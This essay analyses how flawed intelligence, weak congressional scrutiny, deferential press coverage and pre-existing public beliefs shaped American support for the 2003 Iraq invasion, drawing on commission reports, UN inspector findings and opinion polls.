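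Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's purchases. They thought that any equipment Iraq bought through front companies must be for weapons. But Iraq also bought ordinary goods this way, because the UN was slow to approve orders and sometimes refused legitimate ones, and because secret deals let officials take a share of the money.

In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The official responsible for the Middle East said it would have been very hard to publish one, even as an exercise. Such a paper would probably not have convinced many people. The head of the Iraq Survey Group said only six or seven senior Iraqis were likely to have known of the decision to stop the programmes. When Saddam told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still did not believe him. One human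 source came close to the explanation before the war when he said that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons because in the Middle East that would be suicidal.

It would therefore be unfair to blame the agencies for failing to discover the truth. The commissioners blamed them for not seeing how weak their evidence was and not telling the government. An estimate that kept to the evidence could still have said that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons. It would also have said that the case for new biological weapons depended on a man whom no American had been allowed to question, that the case for new chemical production depended on some trucks, and that the government's nuclear experts thought the tubes were for rockets. The estimate did admit on page 13 that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but by then it had stated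 twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

For months, Bush and his closest advisers had also been receiving the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that intelligence officers present each morning. The White House refused to show the relevant articles to the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the commissioners saw a selection and found the same faults as in the estimate, but worse. Some headlines were more alarming than the articles beneath them, and there was little room for doubts. Some articles used information from the fabricator whom the DIA had already exposed, and others attributed claims to several sources when the claims came almost entirely from one.

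The briefing process also produced repetition. When a senior official asked a question about Iraq, the agencies often answered in another article, which other officials then read as further news. The WMD Commission told Bush that the headlines and repetition had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. By the time the estimate appeared, officials had seen so many of these articles that they may have read "moderate confidence" as stronger than the analysts meant.

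## Why Congress, the press and the UN inspections did not stop the war

In the six months before the invasion, Congress, allied governments, journalists and UN inspectors each had a chance to test the claims about Iraq's weapons. Congress had the most power to act on what it found, because Bush wanted it to authorize the use of force.

### A public paper without the doubts

Most Americans could learn about the October 2002 estimate only through an unclassified white paper, which the CIA published on 4 October. The White House had requested the paper in May, and Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a July draft predates the estimate it supposedly summarised. Officials later declassified the estimate's key judgments, reworded them and put them at the front of the paper.

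| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all its key aspects are active | The same statement as a fact |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
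| Drones | Probably for biological agents; the Air Force disagrees and explains why | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
| Use of biological agents | Delivery by bombs, missiles, sprayers and secret agents | The same, with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added |

Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, complained that the changes "broke all in one direction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The official in charge said "we judge" was missing because he had told the drafter to avoid "we", as he did not know whether the paper would carry the agencies' name. A note he wrote in May supports him. But a similar paper the agencies published in 1998 hardly used "we" and still expressed doubt with words like "apparently" and "probably". Avoiding "we" also does not explain why the admission about chemical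 stocks was removed.

Officials said they had not named the dissenting agencies because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would believe. This was a weak reason for the tubes, since Iraq had already told inspectors about its rockets. The claim that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges depended on counting the agencies that intercept messages and take satellite pictures. The four agencies that analysed every kind of evidence split two to two.

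Nobody could tell the committee who had added the phrase about the homeland. In the classified version, the agencies had written that Iraq would probably try such an attack only if Saddam feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

The classified summary had faults too. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, CIA analysts regretted that the summary's opening judgments stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and would have preferred "we assess" or "we judge". A State Department analyst worried that the summary did not reflect the full text, which many readers never reach.

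### Who read the estimate

Members of Congress and their cleared staff could read the whole classified estimate, not just the white paper, in the ten days before the vote, but few senators did. In a 2007 survey for The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 of the senators who had voted said they had read it all, and another 38 said they had not or could not remember. The true number of readers may be lower, because by then a senator would have been embarrassed to admit not reading it. The Washington Post had earlier reported that no more than six senators read beyond the summary, though the intelligence committee says it has no record of who did.

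Many of the others relied on briefings. John Kerry, who voted to authorize the war, said he had skipped the full text because he "got it from them straight", meaning from senior members of the administration, who were asking for his vote.

Senators who read the estimate reached different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said its findings were enough to make him vote against war, while Pat Roberts said they convinced him that Saddam had the weapons. Joe Biden, who said he had read it, voted yes. Bob Graham, the intelligence committee's chairman, voted no and cited the dissents of the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*.

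A careful reader of the estimate could not have discovered the truth about Curveball, whom it called credible, but would have learned that the government's own nuclear experts thought the tubes were for rockets. The experts' view mattered because many members of Congress who voted for the resolution named the nuclear threat as a main reason (Kaufmann 2004, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*).

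### A vote before the election

On 8 September Cheney indicated that the administration wanted Congress to vote before it adjourned in October. The whole House and a third of the Senate were up for election on 5 November. Bush's father had waited until after the 1990 midterm elections to ask Congress for authority to fight Iraq.

The hearings were brief and mostly deferential. At a hearing on 17 September, Senator Richard Lugar said that the president did not have a national estimate on Iraq. Tenet answered that he saw Bush six mornings a week and gave him the intelligence. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October. Kaufmann found that none of them questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

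The House passed the resolution by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 23 early the next day. Nearly all Republicans voted for it. House Democrats voted 126 to 81 against it, and Senate Democrats voted 29 to 21 in favour. Democratic leaders in both chambers had supported the resolution, so its opponents had nobody of much standing to organise them.

Some supporters of the resolution said they did not want an immediate war. Kerry argued that Bush should try inspections first and that a credible threat of force would help. This was reasonable, since Iraq probably would not have let the inspectors back in without such a threat. But the resolution let Bush decide when diplomacy had failed. Senator Levin's proposal to authorise force only if the Security Council approved it lost by 75 votes to 24. Congress had therefore given its permission nearly seven weeks before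 the inspectors began work, and Bush did not have to ask again once they had reported.

### Britain's dossier

Blair's government published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. Its nuclear section was fairly cautious. British officials wrote that Iraq could not make a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective, and that without effective sanctions it would need at least five years to make enough material for one.

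The dossier became famous for another claim, made in Blair's foreword, that Iraq's military planning allowed for some chemical or biological weapons to be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. British intelligence had received the information second-hand, and it concerned battlefield munitions. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that Saddam could attack British bases in Cyprus at 45 minutes' notice. Within days, Bush was repeating the claim and attributing it to the British government.

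Brian Jones, the chief specialist on these weapons in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, objected to the dossier's strongest claims. His superiors told him that a new report had settled the matter but was too secret to show him. He was one of the few British officials with the expertise to judge it. British intelligence withdrew the report after the war because its source was unreliable. Jones describes his attempts to moderate the dossier in his memoir, *Failing Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists calls those attempts mostly unsuccessful.

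Prados thinks the drafts add to the evidence that Washington and London colluded to build support for an invasion. Even without collusion, Britain was a poor check on the American case, because the two governments shared much of their intelligence and Blair had already accepted the goal.

Governments that opposed the war, such as France, Germany and Russia, argued for more inspections, although most of them also suspected that Iraq still had weapons. They could refuse their votes in the Security Council, and in March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution authorising force. Without one, the invasion lacked clear legal authority, but the governments that opposed it could not prevent it.

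### The newspapers

The New York Times reported on its front page on 8 September 2002 that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which unnamed American officials believed were for centrifuges. Cheney discussed the tubes on television that morning and credited the newspaper. Rice told CNN the same day that such tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The newspaper had got the story from the government, but a viewer could easily have thought that the two had reached the same conclusion separately.

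The Energy Department had been disputing the centrifuge theory for more than a year. The Times mentioned the disagreement on 13 September, deep in an article on an inside page.

Journalists who looked for doubters could find them. Knight Ridder, which owned newspapers in cities such as Philadelphia and Miami, had Washington reporters who relied less on senior officials and more on lower-ranking staff. In October 2002 Warren Strobel, Jonathan Landay and John Walcott quoted an intelligence official who said that analysts felt pressure from the Pentagon "to cook the intelligence books". A dozen other people they interviewed agreed, and none disagreed. But Knight Ridder owned no paper in Washington or New York, so decision-makers were less likely to see its work.

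The Washington Post also ran sceptical stories, but often far from the front page. In September 2002 it reported on page 18 that independent experts doubted the centrifuge theory. Its media reporter, Howard Kurtz, reviewed the coverage in August 2004 and counted more than 140 front-page articles that focused on the administration's case against Iraq. Articles questioning the evidence had mostly run on inside pages, if they ran at all. The New York Times had published its own review in May 2004. Its editors admitted that some coverage had not been rigorous enough, and that they had given dramatic claims from Iraqi exiles prominent space while sometimes burying articles that cast doubt on them.

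Television was no better. A media watchdog counted 393 people quoted in four networks' evening news stories about Iraq from 30 January to 12 February 2003. More than half were American officials. Only 17 percent of all those quoted expressed scepticism about American policy, and most of these sceptics were Iraqis or other foreigners. Sceptical Americans made up 4 percent of the total. Any newsroom would have quoted officials heavily in those two weeks, which included Powell's speech to the Security Council, but one might still have expected a few more independent experts.

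American reporters were unusually deferential on foreign policy long before 2001. Duck of Minerva's *Patriot games* (2008) describes a study in which Steven Clayman and colleagues examined more than 4,600 questions from presidential press conferences between 1953 and 2000. Journalists were twice as likely to be cautious and deferential on foreign and military matters as on domestic ones, in war and in peace. The researchers thought this might be because reporters have little independent information on foreign affairs, or because they feel patriotic. Kaufmann adds that in the Iraq case reporters may also have feared losing access to officials. They also had few leading politicians to quote against the war, so the opposition's silence in Congress made coverage more one-sided.

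### Powell's speech

Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Audiences trusted him more than they trusted most of the administration because he was known to be cautious about war. In December the White House had asked the CIA for a response to Iraq's weapons declaration, then complained that the draft contained less evidence than the October estimate. By 24 January White House officials thought the nuclear part was weak and requested more material. Four days later the CIA learned that Powell would give the speech.

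Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the draft with analysts. He wanted every piece of intelligence corroborated, although two of the CIA participants later said they knew of no rule against using single sources. On 31 January the State Department's intelligence bureau gave him a list of 38 items it considered weak or unsubstantiated, and his team removed or fixed 28 of them. The final speech also left out the claim about uranium from Africa, which Bush had made a week earlier, and a claim that the tubes were so delicate that rolling one under a hand would ruin it. Energy Department engineers later said the claim about the tubes was false.

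Powell told the Council that every statement was "backed up by sources, solid sources", but his speech still contained several doubtful claims. He said the tubes' specifications far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets, although the bureau had objected again on 3 February that an American rocket had similar specifications. He also described mobile biological factories, largely on Curveball's word.

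Some of the new material was no better. Powell said Iraq had tried to buy a plant for making magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. The comparison meant little, because the old magnets of that weight were made of a different alloy and the old centrifuges used a tube nearly twice as wide as the disputed tubes. He also said sources had described a missile brigade hiding biological warheads in palm groves and moving them every one to four weeks. The agencies later produced only one report supporting this, from the month before he spoke.

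Powell showed the Council a satellite picture, taken two days before the inspections resumed, of trucks at a vaccine institute, and said such activity was almost never seen there. Several imagery analysts thought the activity was routine. One of them had raised this informally with his supervisors, but his agency had no procedure for an independent review, and he was surprised to find the claim in the speech.

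Powell did more checking than anyone else who made the public case, and he improved the speech considerably. But he mostly asked the CIA whether his words matched what it believed, and it agreed with everything in the final version. He would have needed someone to check the source to expose Curveball, and the people in the room had either failed to do so or did not know it was necessary.

Powell's claims about the palm groves and the trucks also meant that the inspectors' failure to find weapons would seem to confirm his account, since Iraq was supposedly moving them constantly.

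### What the inspectors found

The inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, which handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, handled nuclear matters. By the end of February the UN's teams had carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites, according to Crail.

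ElBaradei's findings were the clearer of the two. By 7 March his inspectors had visited 141 sites, including 21 new ones that governments had suggested. He told the Security Council that the tubes were very unlikely to be for centrifuges and that the papers on uranium from Niger were not authentic. He had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Many of the old nuclear buildings were too dilapidated to use again without renovation.

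Blix was more critical of Iraq. In January he told the Council that it did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he listed chemical and biological materials it had still not accounted for. His teams found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March. But he had found no chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make them. By 7 March he was calling Iraq's cooperation "proactive". He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

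Within days of Powell's speech, the inspectors also went to the place where Curveball said trailers had carried biological equipment in and out. They found that the wall across the route was permanent, and they found nothing to support his story. A 2005 post in Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq’s missing WMD, written at the time* concludes that this had discredited him before the invasion. The Americans could have compared the inspectors' findings with the satellite pictures that had worried two foreign intelligence services in 2001.

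The administration mostly responded by questioning the inspectors. On 16 March Cheney said that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Saddam. His criticism was fair for the years before 1991, when the agency checked mainly what Iraq declared and missed a secret programme. But after the Gulf War its inspectors had much greater powers and dismantled that programme. American intelligence had accepted their conclusions for most of the 1990s.

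Officials had a better argument about time. Iraq was cooperating because a large army was on its border, and the United States could not keep the army there indefinitely. If the troops went home, Iraq might start obstructing inspections again, as it had in the 1990s. Officials also said that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and that the inspectors did not have to find weapons. The UN resolutions did put that duty on Iraq, but a country that had destroyed its weapons without witnesses could be unable to prove it.

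These were reasons to keep up the pressure on Iraq, but they did not excuse the failure to reconsider the intelligence. The agencies had written the October estimate before the inspectors returned. Crail cites people familiar with the Senate's investigation who said that apparently neither the agencies nor the White House revisited the estimate's findings in light of the inspectors' reports.

### What an empty search is worth

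Even an official who was already convinced that Iraq had hidden weapons should have become less sure when inspectors found none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the official is 90 percent sure, and a search would miss real weapons one time in five. In 100 such situations, Iraq has weapons in 90, and the search misses them in 18. In the other 10, there is nothing to find. That makes 28 empty searches, and Iraq has weapons in 18 of those cases, so after one empty search the official should be about 64 percent sure.

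A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce it to about 26 percent. The 760 inspections were far from independent, because a single method of concealment could have defeated hundreds of them. Repeating the calculation 760 times would therefore not show that Iraq was innocent.

To stay at least 85 percent sure after a search that found nothing, the same official would have to believe that such a search would miss real weapons at least about 63 percent of the time. This was believable for a few trailers or some barrels of chemicals, but much less so for a nuclear programme, which needs large buildings full of specialised equipment that is hard to move. ElBaradei told the Council that intrusive inspections could establish whether a country had such a programme even without its full cooperation.

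By mid-March 2003, a reasonable person could still have suspected that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons. But the nuclear claim, which had done most to persuade Congress, should have lost much of its credibility.

### Did the "marketplace of ideas" fail?

Many political scientists believe democracies are better than dictatorships at rejecting bad arguments for war. Voters pay for wars and fight in them, so they have reason to examine the case carefully, and the press, independent experts and opposition parties expose its weaknesses. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann argues that it failed over Iraq, because most Americans accepted the administration's claims even though the information needed to refute nearly all of them was available before the war.

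He gives five causes. The administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq to whether Saddam might attack Americans at home. It controlled secret intelligence and could choose which parts to release. Presidents have more authority on foreign policy than their critics. The press, experts and opposition were too weak or divided to compensate. The shock of September 11 also made people less sceptical.

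A policy can gain a majority when the question changes, even if nobody changes their mind about the original question. If 60 of 100 voters think containment is enough to protect Iraq's neighbours, a war to protect them lacks a majority. But suppose the question becomes whether the country can risk an Iraqi attack on an American city. If 35 of the 40 hawks and 30 of the 60 supporters of containment say no, war has 65 votes. Kaufmann compares this with the 1850s, when the Republicans, whose predecessors had usually lost elections over economic policy, won power by making slavery the main issue and splitting the Democrats.

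His account explains why Democrats divided in October 2002, but it puts too little blame on the intelligence agencies. He writes that the agencies' mistakes did not cause the intelligence failures, and that CIA analysts had already rejected the centrifuge theory. The CIA was actually the theory's main supporter. His error is understandable because he wrote before the Senate committee published its findings in July 2004, but it affects his conclusion. An open debate could have used the Energy Department's dissent and ElBaradei's reports to test the nuclear claim. Few outsiders could have tested Curveball's story, and even many independent experts thought that Iraq probably had chemical or biological programmes.

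His one suggested reform has the same problem. He would protect intelligence from politicians by having fewer political appointees in the agencies and giving their heads longer terms. This might have made Tenet readier to contradict the White House, but it would not have corrected the tubes error, because career analysts made it.

Ronald Krebs replied to Kaufmann in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), and put much more weight on September 11. Krebs argues that after the attacks, people judged threats by what was possible and paid less attention to what was likely. Democrats could say that Saddam probably had no nuclear programme, but saying so no longer won arguments. Even those whom the administration had not convinced kept quiet, because they had no reply the public would accept. Krebs calls them victims of "rhetorical coercion".

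In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), Daniel Nexon quotes Krebs at length and finds most of this persuasive. But he sees a risk of circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure does not show that every possible opposition would have failed. Better organised opponents might have found arguments that appealed to people's emotions as well as to the evidence. He also suspects that some Democrats shared the public's fear and were not just afraid to speak.

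Jane Kellett Cramer argues in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) that pressure to be patriotic explains the silence better than presidential power or public fear does. In her view, Americans came to expect during the Cold War that politicians would avoid debating national security and defer to the president on war. Clayman's study fits her argument quite well, because it found deference among reporters decades before September 2001. But it also fits Kaufmann's point about presidential authority, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

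The votes in Congress suggest that opposition was possible. A majority of House Democrats voted no, less than four weeks before an election and with the same memories of September 11 as everyone else. Terrorists had not attacked Britain in 2001, and its public was more hostile to the war than the American public, but the House of Commons still approved the invasion by 412 votes to 149 after a full debate on 18 March 2003. This suggests that a legislature could accept the case for war without the fear caused by an attack at home, though loyalty to Blair and the alliance with Washington also influenced the result.

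Kaufmann acknowledges that one case cannot show whether such failures are common. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, sees a long tradition of governments overstating threats when they want the public to make sacrifices. To find out how often the public resists, scholars would also have to study the exaggerated threats that did not lead to war.

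## What the public believed, and why

In his account of the marketplace of ideas, Kaufmann argues that the administration persuaded Americans to accept the war. More than 70 percent supported it when it began, and about half thought Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks of 11 September. But many had suspected him within days of the attacks, a year before Bush began making the public case for an invasion. If leaders mostly drew on existing suspicion and anger, a more sceptical press or opposition might have changed fewer minds than Kaufmann's argument implies.

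### How many people blamed Saddam

A Time poll a few days after the attacks found that 34 percent of Americans thought it very likely that Saddam was involved, and another 44 percent thought it somewhat likely. But 78 percent thought it very likely that bin Laden was personally involved, so most people saw Saddam as a second suspect.

Pollsters kept asking about Saddam for the next two years. *Public Convinced Saddam Is a Terrorist* (Carlson, 2003) reported on a Gallup poll from the week before the invasion. *Hussein Link to 9/11 Lingers in Many Minds* (Milbank and Deane, 2003) reported on a Washington Post poll from later that year. In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) used a series of polls by their own research centre, the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA).

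| Poll | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time, September 2001 | How likely it was that Saddam was involved | 78% very or somewhat likely |
| PIPA, January 2003 | Whether Iraq had played an important role | 68% yes, including 13% who thought there was conclusive evidence |
| Gallup, March 2003 | Whether Saddam was personally involved | 51% yes, 41% no |
| PIPA, 2003 | Which of several descriptions fitted Iraq's ties with al-Qaeda | About 20% chose direct involvement in the attacks |
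| Washington Post, published September 2003 | How likely it was that Saddam was involved | 69% at least likely |

In 2003, either a fifth or two-thirds of Americans blamed Saddam for 9/11, depending on the question. When pollsters asked whether his involvement was likely, people with only a vague suspicion could say yes. When PIPA offered a range of answers, many people chose a weaker link, such as that Iraq had given al-Qaeda substantial support but had no part in the attacks.

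"When Osama Became Saddam", a 2004 article by Scott Althaus and Devon Largio, examined every publicly available survey question on Saddam's responsibility for 9/11 and tracked how much attention Bush and the news media gave to him and to bin Laden. The University of Illinois' *Polls, not Bush Administration, helped shape Americans’ bias against Saddam* reports its conclusions. In the first surveys, people who could name a culprit mainly named bin Laden. Pollsters then switched to fixed-choice questions, often about Saddam alone, which made the belief that he was responsible look more common than it was. Althaus and Largio argue that this belief "was not a product of the Bush administration's information campaign". Nearly seven months before the attacks, 73 percent of Americans had already said in a poll by another firm that Saddam was likely to organise terrorism against American targets.

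The order of events supports Althaus and Largio, since a speech in September 2002 cannot have caused a belief that people held in September 2001. But Bush's campaign may have preserved the belief, which might otherwise have collapsed because investigators were finding nothing against Saddam. In June 2003, 71 percent of Americans told PIPA that the administration had implied Saddam was involved in the attacks. Althaus and Largio describe the public as "self-correcting", which seems too generous because the likelihood figure fell by only nine points in two years.

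### What Bush's speeches added

Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, attribute much more influence to the speeches. They analysed Bush's speeches on terrorism and Iraq from 11 September 2001 to 1 May 2003. In 12 of the 13 he gave from September 2002 onwards, he mentioned Iraq and terror in the same paragraph, and in 10 he mentioned them in the same sentence. Seven of the speeches had a paragraph that mentioned both Iraq and 11 September.

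Bush never said in public that Saddam was behind the attacks. In January 2003 he asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers with other weapons, "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". He was warning that Saddam might arm terrorists in the future, but because he used the real hijackers as his example, a half-attentive listener could easily have thought he meant that Saddam had been involved in 9/11.

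Gershkoff and Kushner's best evidence that speeches changed opinion comes from interviewing the same people twice, which rules out a more hawkish second sample as the explanation. After Bush's January speech, 38 percent thought there was enough evidence that Saddam and al-Qaeda were connected. After Powell's speech to the Security Council eight days later, 68 percent did. Ten percent of Americans also said that Powell's speech had converted them to supporting the war. People often misremember their earlier opinions, but this reported shift was largest among Democrats, who had little reason to flatter the administration.

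Gallup's results make it less clear what Powell changed. In March 2003, 88 percent of Americans thought Saddam supported terrorists who planned to attack the United States, and about half blamed him for 11 September. Both figures had barely changed since August 2002, before the campaign began. Powell and Bush seem to have convinced people that the government could prove what they already suspected. That could still have made a large difference to support for war, because people may suspect a foreign ruler for years without wanting to invade his country.

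Gershkoff and Kushner cannot show that the campaign raised support for war from a low level. Their graph begins on 11 September 2002, which they wrongly describe as the date of the first polling on Iraq, and at least 55 percent supported the war in every poll they used. They also found that people who followed news about Iraq closely were 15 percent more likely to support the war than people who ignored it, but people who already supported the war may have followed the news more closely.

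They reject the idea that fear of Iraq's weapons explains the support, partly because 64 percent of Americans wanted Saddam removed whether or not inspectors found any weapons. But someone certain that Iraq was hiding weapons could want him removed even if inspectors found none. Their other reason is that from January 2002 Bush mentioned WMD only 2.3 times per speech, against 12.2 mentions of terrorism. They counted "weapons of mass destruction" but not "nuclear" or "chemical", so they probably undercounted his references to weapons. *Rhetoric and Recollection* (2017), a content analysis of the whole administration's official statements, finds more variety in its arguments than they did. At times officials appealed to international law, human rights or freedom more often than to weapons or terrorism.

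In a Gallup poll, only 13 percent of Americans said they supported an invasion mainly because of Saddam's supposed part in 11 September, while 32 percent gave his support for terrorism in general as their main reason. If about 70 percent backed the war, support would have been 57 percent without the first group and 38 percent without the second. People are not very good judges of their own motives, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the specific false belief about 11 September mattered less than the vaguer one that Saddam was in league with terrorists.

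### Television and mistaken beliefs

From June to September 2003, Kull and colleagues asked people about three beliefs that were easier to check: that American forces had found WMD in Iraq, that they had found clear evidence of Saddam working closely with al-Qaeda, and that most people in the world favoured the war. All three were false. Of the 1,362 people who answered all the questions, 60 percent held at least one. The researchers did not count the belief that Saddam was involved in 11 September, because they thought it depended on disputed inferences, but they reported it separately.

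| Main news source | Held at least one of the three false beliefs | Thought Iraq was directly involved in 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 80% | 24% |
| CBS | 71% | 33% |
| ABC | 61% | 23% |
| CNN | 55% | 21% |
| NBC | 55% | 22% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 47% | 14% |
| Public broadcasting | 23% | 10% |

Differences between audiences do not fully explain this pattern. Kull and colleagues controlled for party, education, voting intentions and other factors, and still found more false beliefs among people who relied on Fox or CBS. Among Fox viewers, the share who wrongly thought the Americans had found clear evidence of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda rose from 42 percent of those who ignored news about Iraq to 80 percent of those who followed it very closely. Among newspaper and magazine readers, the share fell from 49 to 32 percent as attention increased.

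But people choose what to watch, and statistical controls cannot account for everything that draws someone to Fox. The second column also varies much less than the first. Fox viewers were hardly more likely than viewers of ABC, NBC or CNN to think that Iraq had taken part in the attacks, so Fox was probably not where most Americans got that idea.

The more of the false beliefs people held, the more likely they were to support the war. Support was 23 percent among people who held none of them, 53 percent among those with one, 78 percent among those with two and 86 percent among those with all three. The odds of supporting the war were roughly twenty times as high for people with all three beliefs as for people with none. After Kull and colleagues adjusted for voting intentions and other factors, the odds were about ten times as high. Part of the raw difference therefore arose because people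 who liked Bush tended both to hold the beliefs and to support his war.

Party loyalty also affected how much the beliefs mattered. The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, quotes Gary Jacobson's finding that Republicans who rejected certain beliefs, such as that Saddam was responsible for the 11 September attacks, supported the war more than Democrats who held them.

It is also unclear whether the beliefs led people to support the war or the other way round. The belief in June that troops had found weapons cannot explain why people supported the invasion in March. In February 2003, before the war, 58 percent of those who thought Iraq was directly involved in 11 September would have accepted an invasion without UN approval, compared with 25 percent of those who saw no connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Afterwards, 69 percent of the first group and 11 percent of the second approved of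 the war. The gap grew from 33 points to 58, as one would expect if some people adjusted their beliefs to suit their opinion of the war, although the comparison is loose because the questions were not identical.

*Whose Views Made the News?* (Hayes and Guardino, 2010) analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between August 2002 and the invasion. The networks quoted administration officials most and rarely quoted Democratic opponents of the war or anti-war groups. But they often quoted foreign opponents, especially Iraqis and officials of countries such as France. According to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*, an early version of the study that covered only ABC and CBS found that about 34 percent of quotations supported the war, 30 percent opposed it and the rest were neutral.

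Gershkoff and Kushner described a one-sided flow of information, but they looked only at 35 front-page New York Times articles, all from the two days after a speech by Bush, when coverage would naturally give him prominence. Hayes and Guardino had a much better sample for judging what ordinary viewers saw. In their book, *Influence from Abroad*, they argue that foreign critics moved many Democrats and independents towards opposing the war while top American politicians supported it.

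In late March 2003 only 35 percent of Americans knew that most people in the world opposed the war, and 31 percent thought that most favoured it. Kull and colleagues suggest that news about the quarrel with France made the foreign opposition look like French obstruction. Of those who knew the world opposed the war, 28 percent agreed with Bush's decision to fight, compared with 81 percent of those who thought the world approved. Beliefs about foreign opinion may have influenced support for the war, but supporters may also have assumed that everyone else agreed with them.

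### Inferring a reason from the war

In *There Must Be a Reason*, Prasad, Perrin and colleagues (2009) tested whether people who believed Saddam Hussein was involved in 9/11 would change their minds when they heard contrary evidence from someone they trusted. They mailed surveys to 1,050 voters in strongly Republican precincts of Illinois and North Carolina. About a quarter replied, and of the 246 people who gave usable answers, 73 percent blamed Saddam for the attacks or thought he had given substantial help.

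The researchers then interviewed 49 of the Bush voters who believed this. The interviewers told them that the 9/11 Commission had found Saddam was not behind the attacks, and showed them a newspaper clipping in which Bush said his administration had never claimed that Saddam and al-Qaeda orchestrated the attacks. Many resisted the correction, though it should have worked if they believed in the link only because officials had misled them. Several denied ever having believed in a link. One man said he had expected a war with Iraq after the attacks, then said he had meant Afghanistan, and called his survey answer a mistake.

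Some of the others assumed that a president would not invade a country without good cause, and concluded that Saddam must have had something to do with 11 September. Prasad and colleagues call this inferred justification. For these people, the belief in Saddam's guilt was partly a result of the war, which reverses the usual account that the belief led people to support it.

The interviews are good at revealing how people reason, which a poll cannot do. But 49 Bush voters who agreed to an interview are not enough to establish how common this reasoning was among Americans, or even among Republicans. People also defend beliefs they got from others, so their resistance to a correction does not prove that the idea didn't come from official speeches. The correction was also weaker than it looks, because Bush denied only that his administration had made the claim. A loyal supporter could accept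 that denial and still believe the claim.

### Anger looking for a target

In a Time poll in September 2001, 62 percent of Americans thought Congress should declare war immediately, and 61 percent were not sure against whom it should declare war. Many people evidently wanted to retaliate before they knew who had attacked them.

In *Revenge in US Public Support for War Against Iraq* (2017), political scientist Peter Liberman and psychologist Linda Skitka studied whether this wish for revenge increased support for attacking Iraq. Some people may have wanted to punish Saddam because they wrongly believed he was responsible for 9/11. Others may have taken out their anger on Iraq without believing it was responsible. Few surveys had measured both the desire for revenge and beliefs about Iraq's guilt, so Liberman and Skitka combined two surveys that many of the same members of an online panel had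 completed.

Liberman and Skitka found support for displacement in a second article, *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq* (2018). Vicarious retribution means punishing members of a group for what other members did. Vengeful anger had the strongest effect on support for the war among people who saw Arabs and Muslims as all much the same, and their anger also lasted longer. It worked partly by making them think worse of Arabs and Muslims in general, which someone who blamed only Saddam would have had no reason to do. Liberman and Skitka think this helps explain why hostility to Iraq rose sharply straight after the attacks, before Bush began accusing Iraq of ties with al-Qaeda.

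Gershkoff and Kushner had argued that prejudice was unlikely to explain support for the Iraq war, because they found that people who disliked Islam or distrusted Arabs were no more likely than others to support the war in Afghanistan. But the Taliban were sheltering the people who had planned the attacks, which gave Americans a reason to support that war whether or not they were prejudiced, and about 80 percent supported sending troops to fight them. Iraq's government had not attacked the United States, so the Iraq war is a better test of whether prejudice mattered, and Liberman and Skitka's result is more convincing.

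Surveys of this kind still cannot prove that anger caused support for the war, because punitive people may be both angrier and more willing to go to war. Liberman (2006), in *An Eye for an Eye*, used support for the death penalty as a rough measure of punitiveness and found evidence that punitiveness increased support for the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. The 1991 war came ten years before the September 11 attacks, so some Americans were already willing to punish Saddam for reasons unrelated to them.

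### Permission without a demand

Americans were open to fighting Iraq well before Bush asked them to. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* reports that in February 1998, seven in ten said they would support an attack on it. An "attack" can mean less than an invasion, but even support this strong did not force Clinton to start a war. He bombed Iraq for a few days that December and left Saddam in power.

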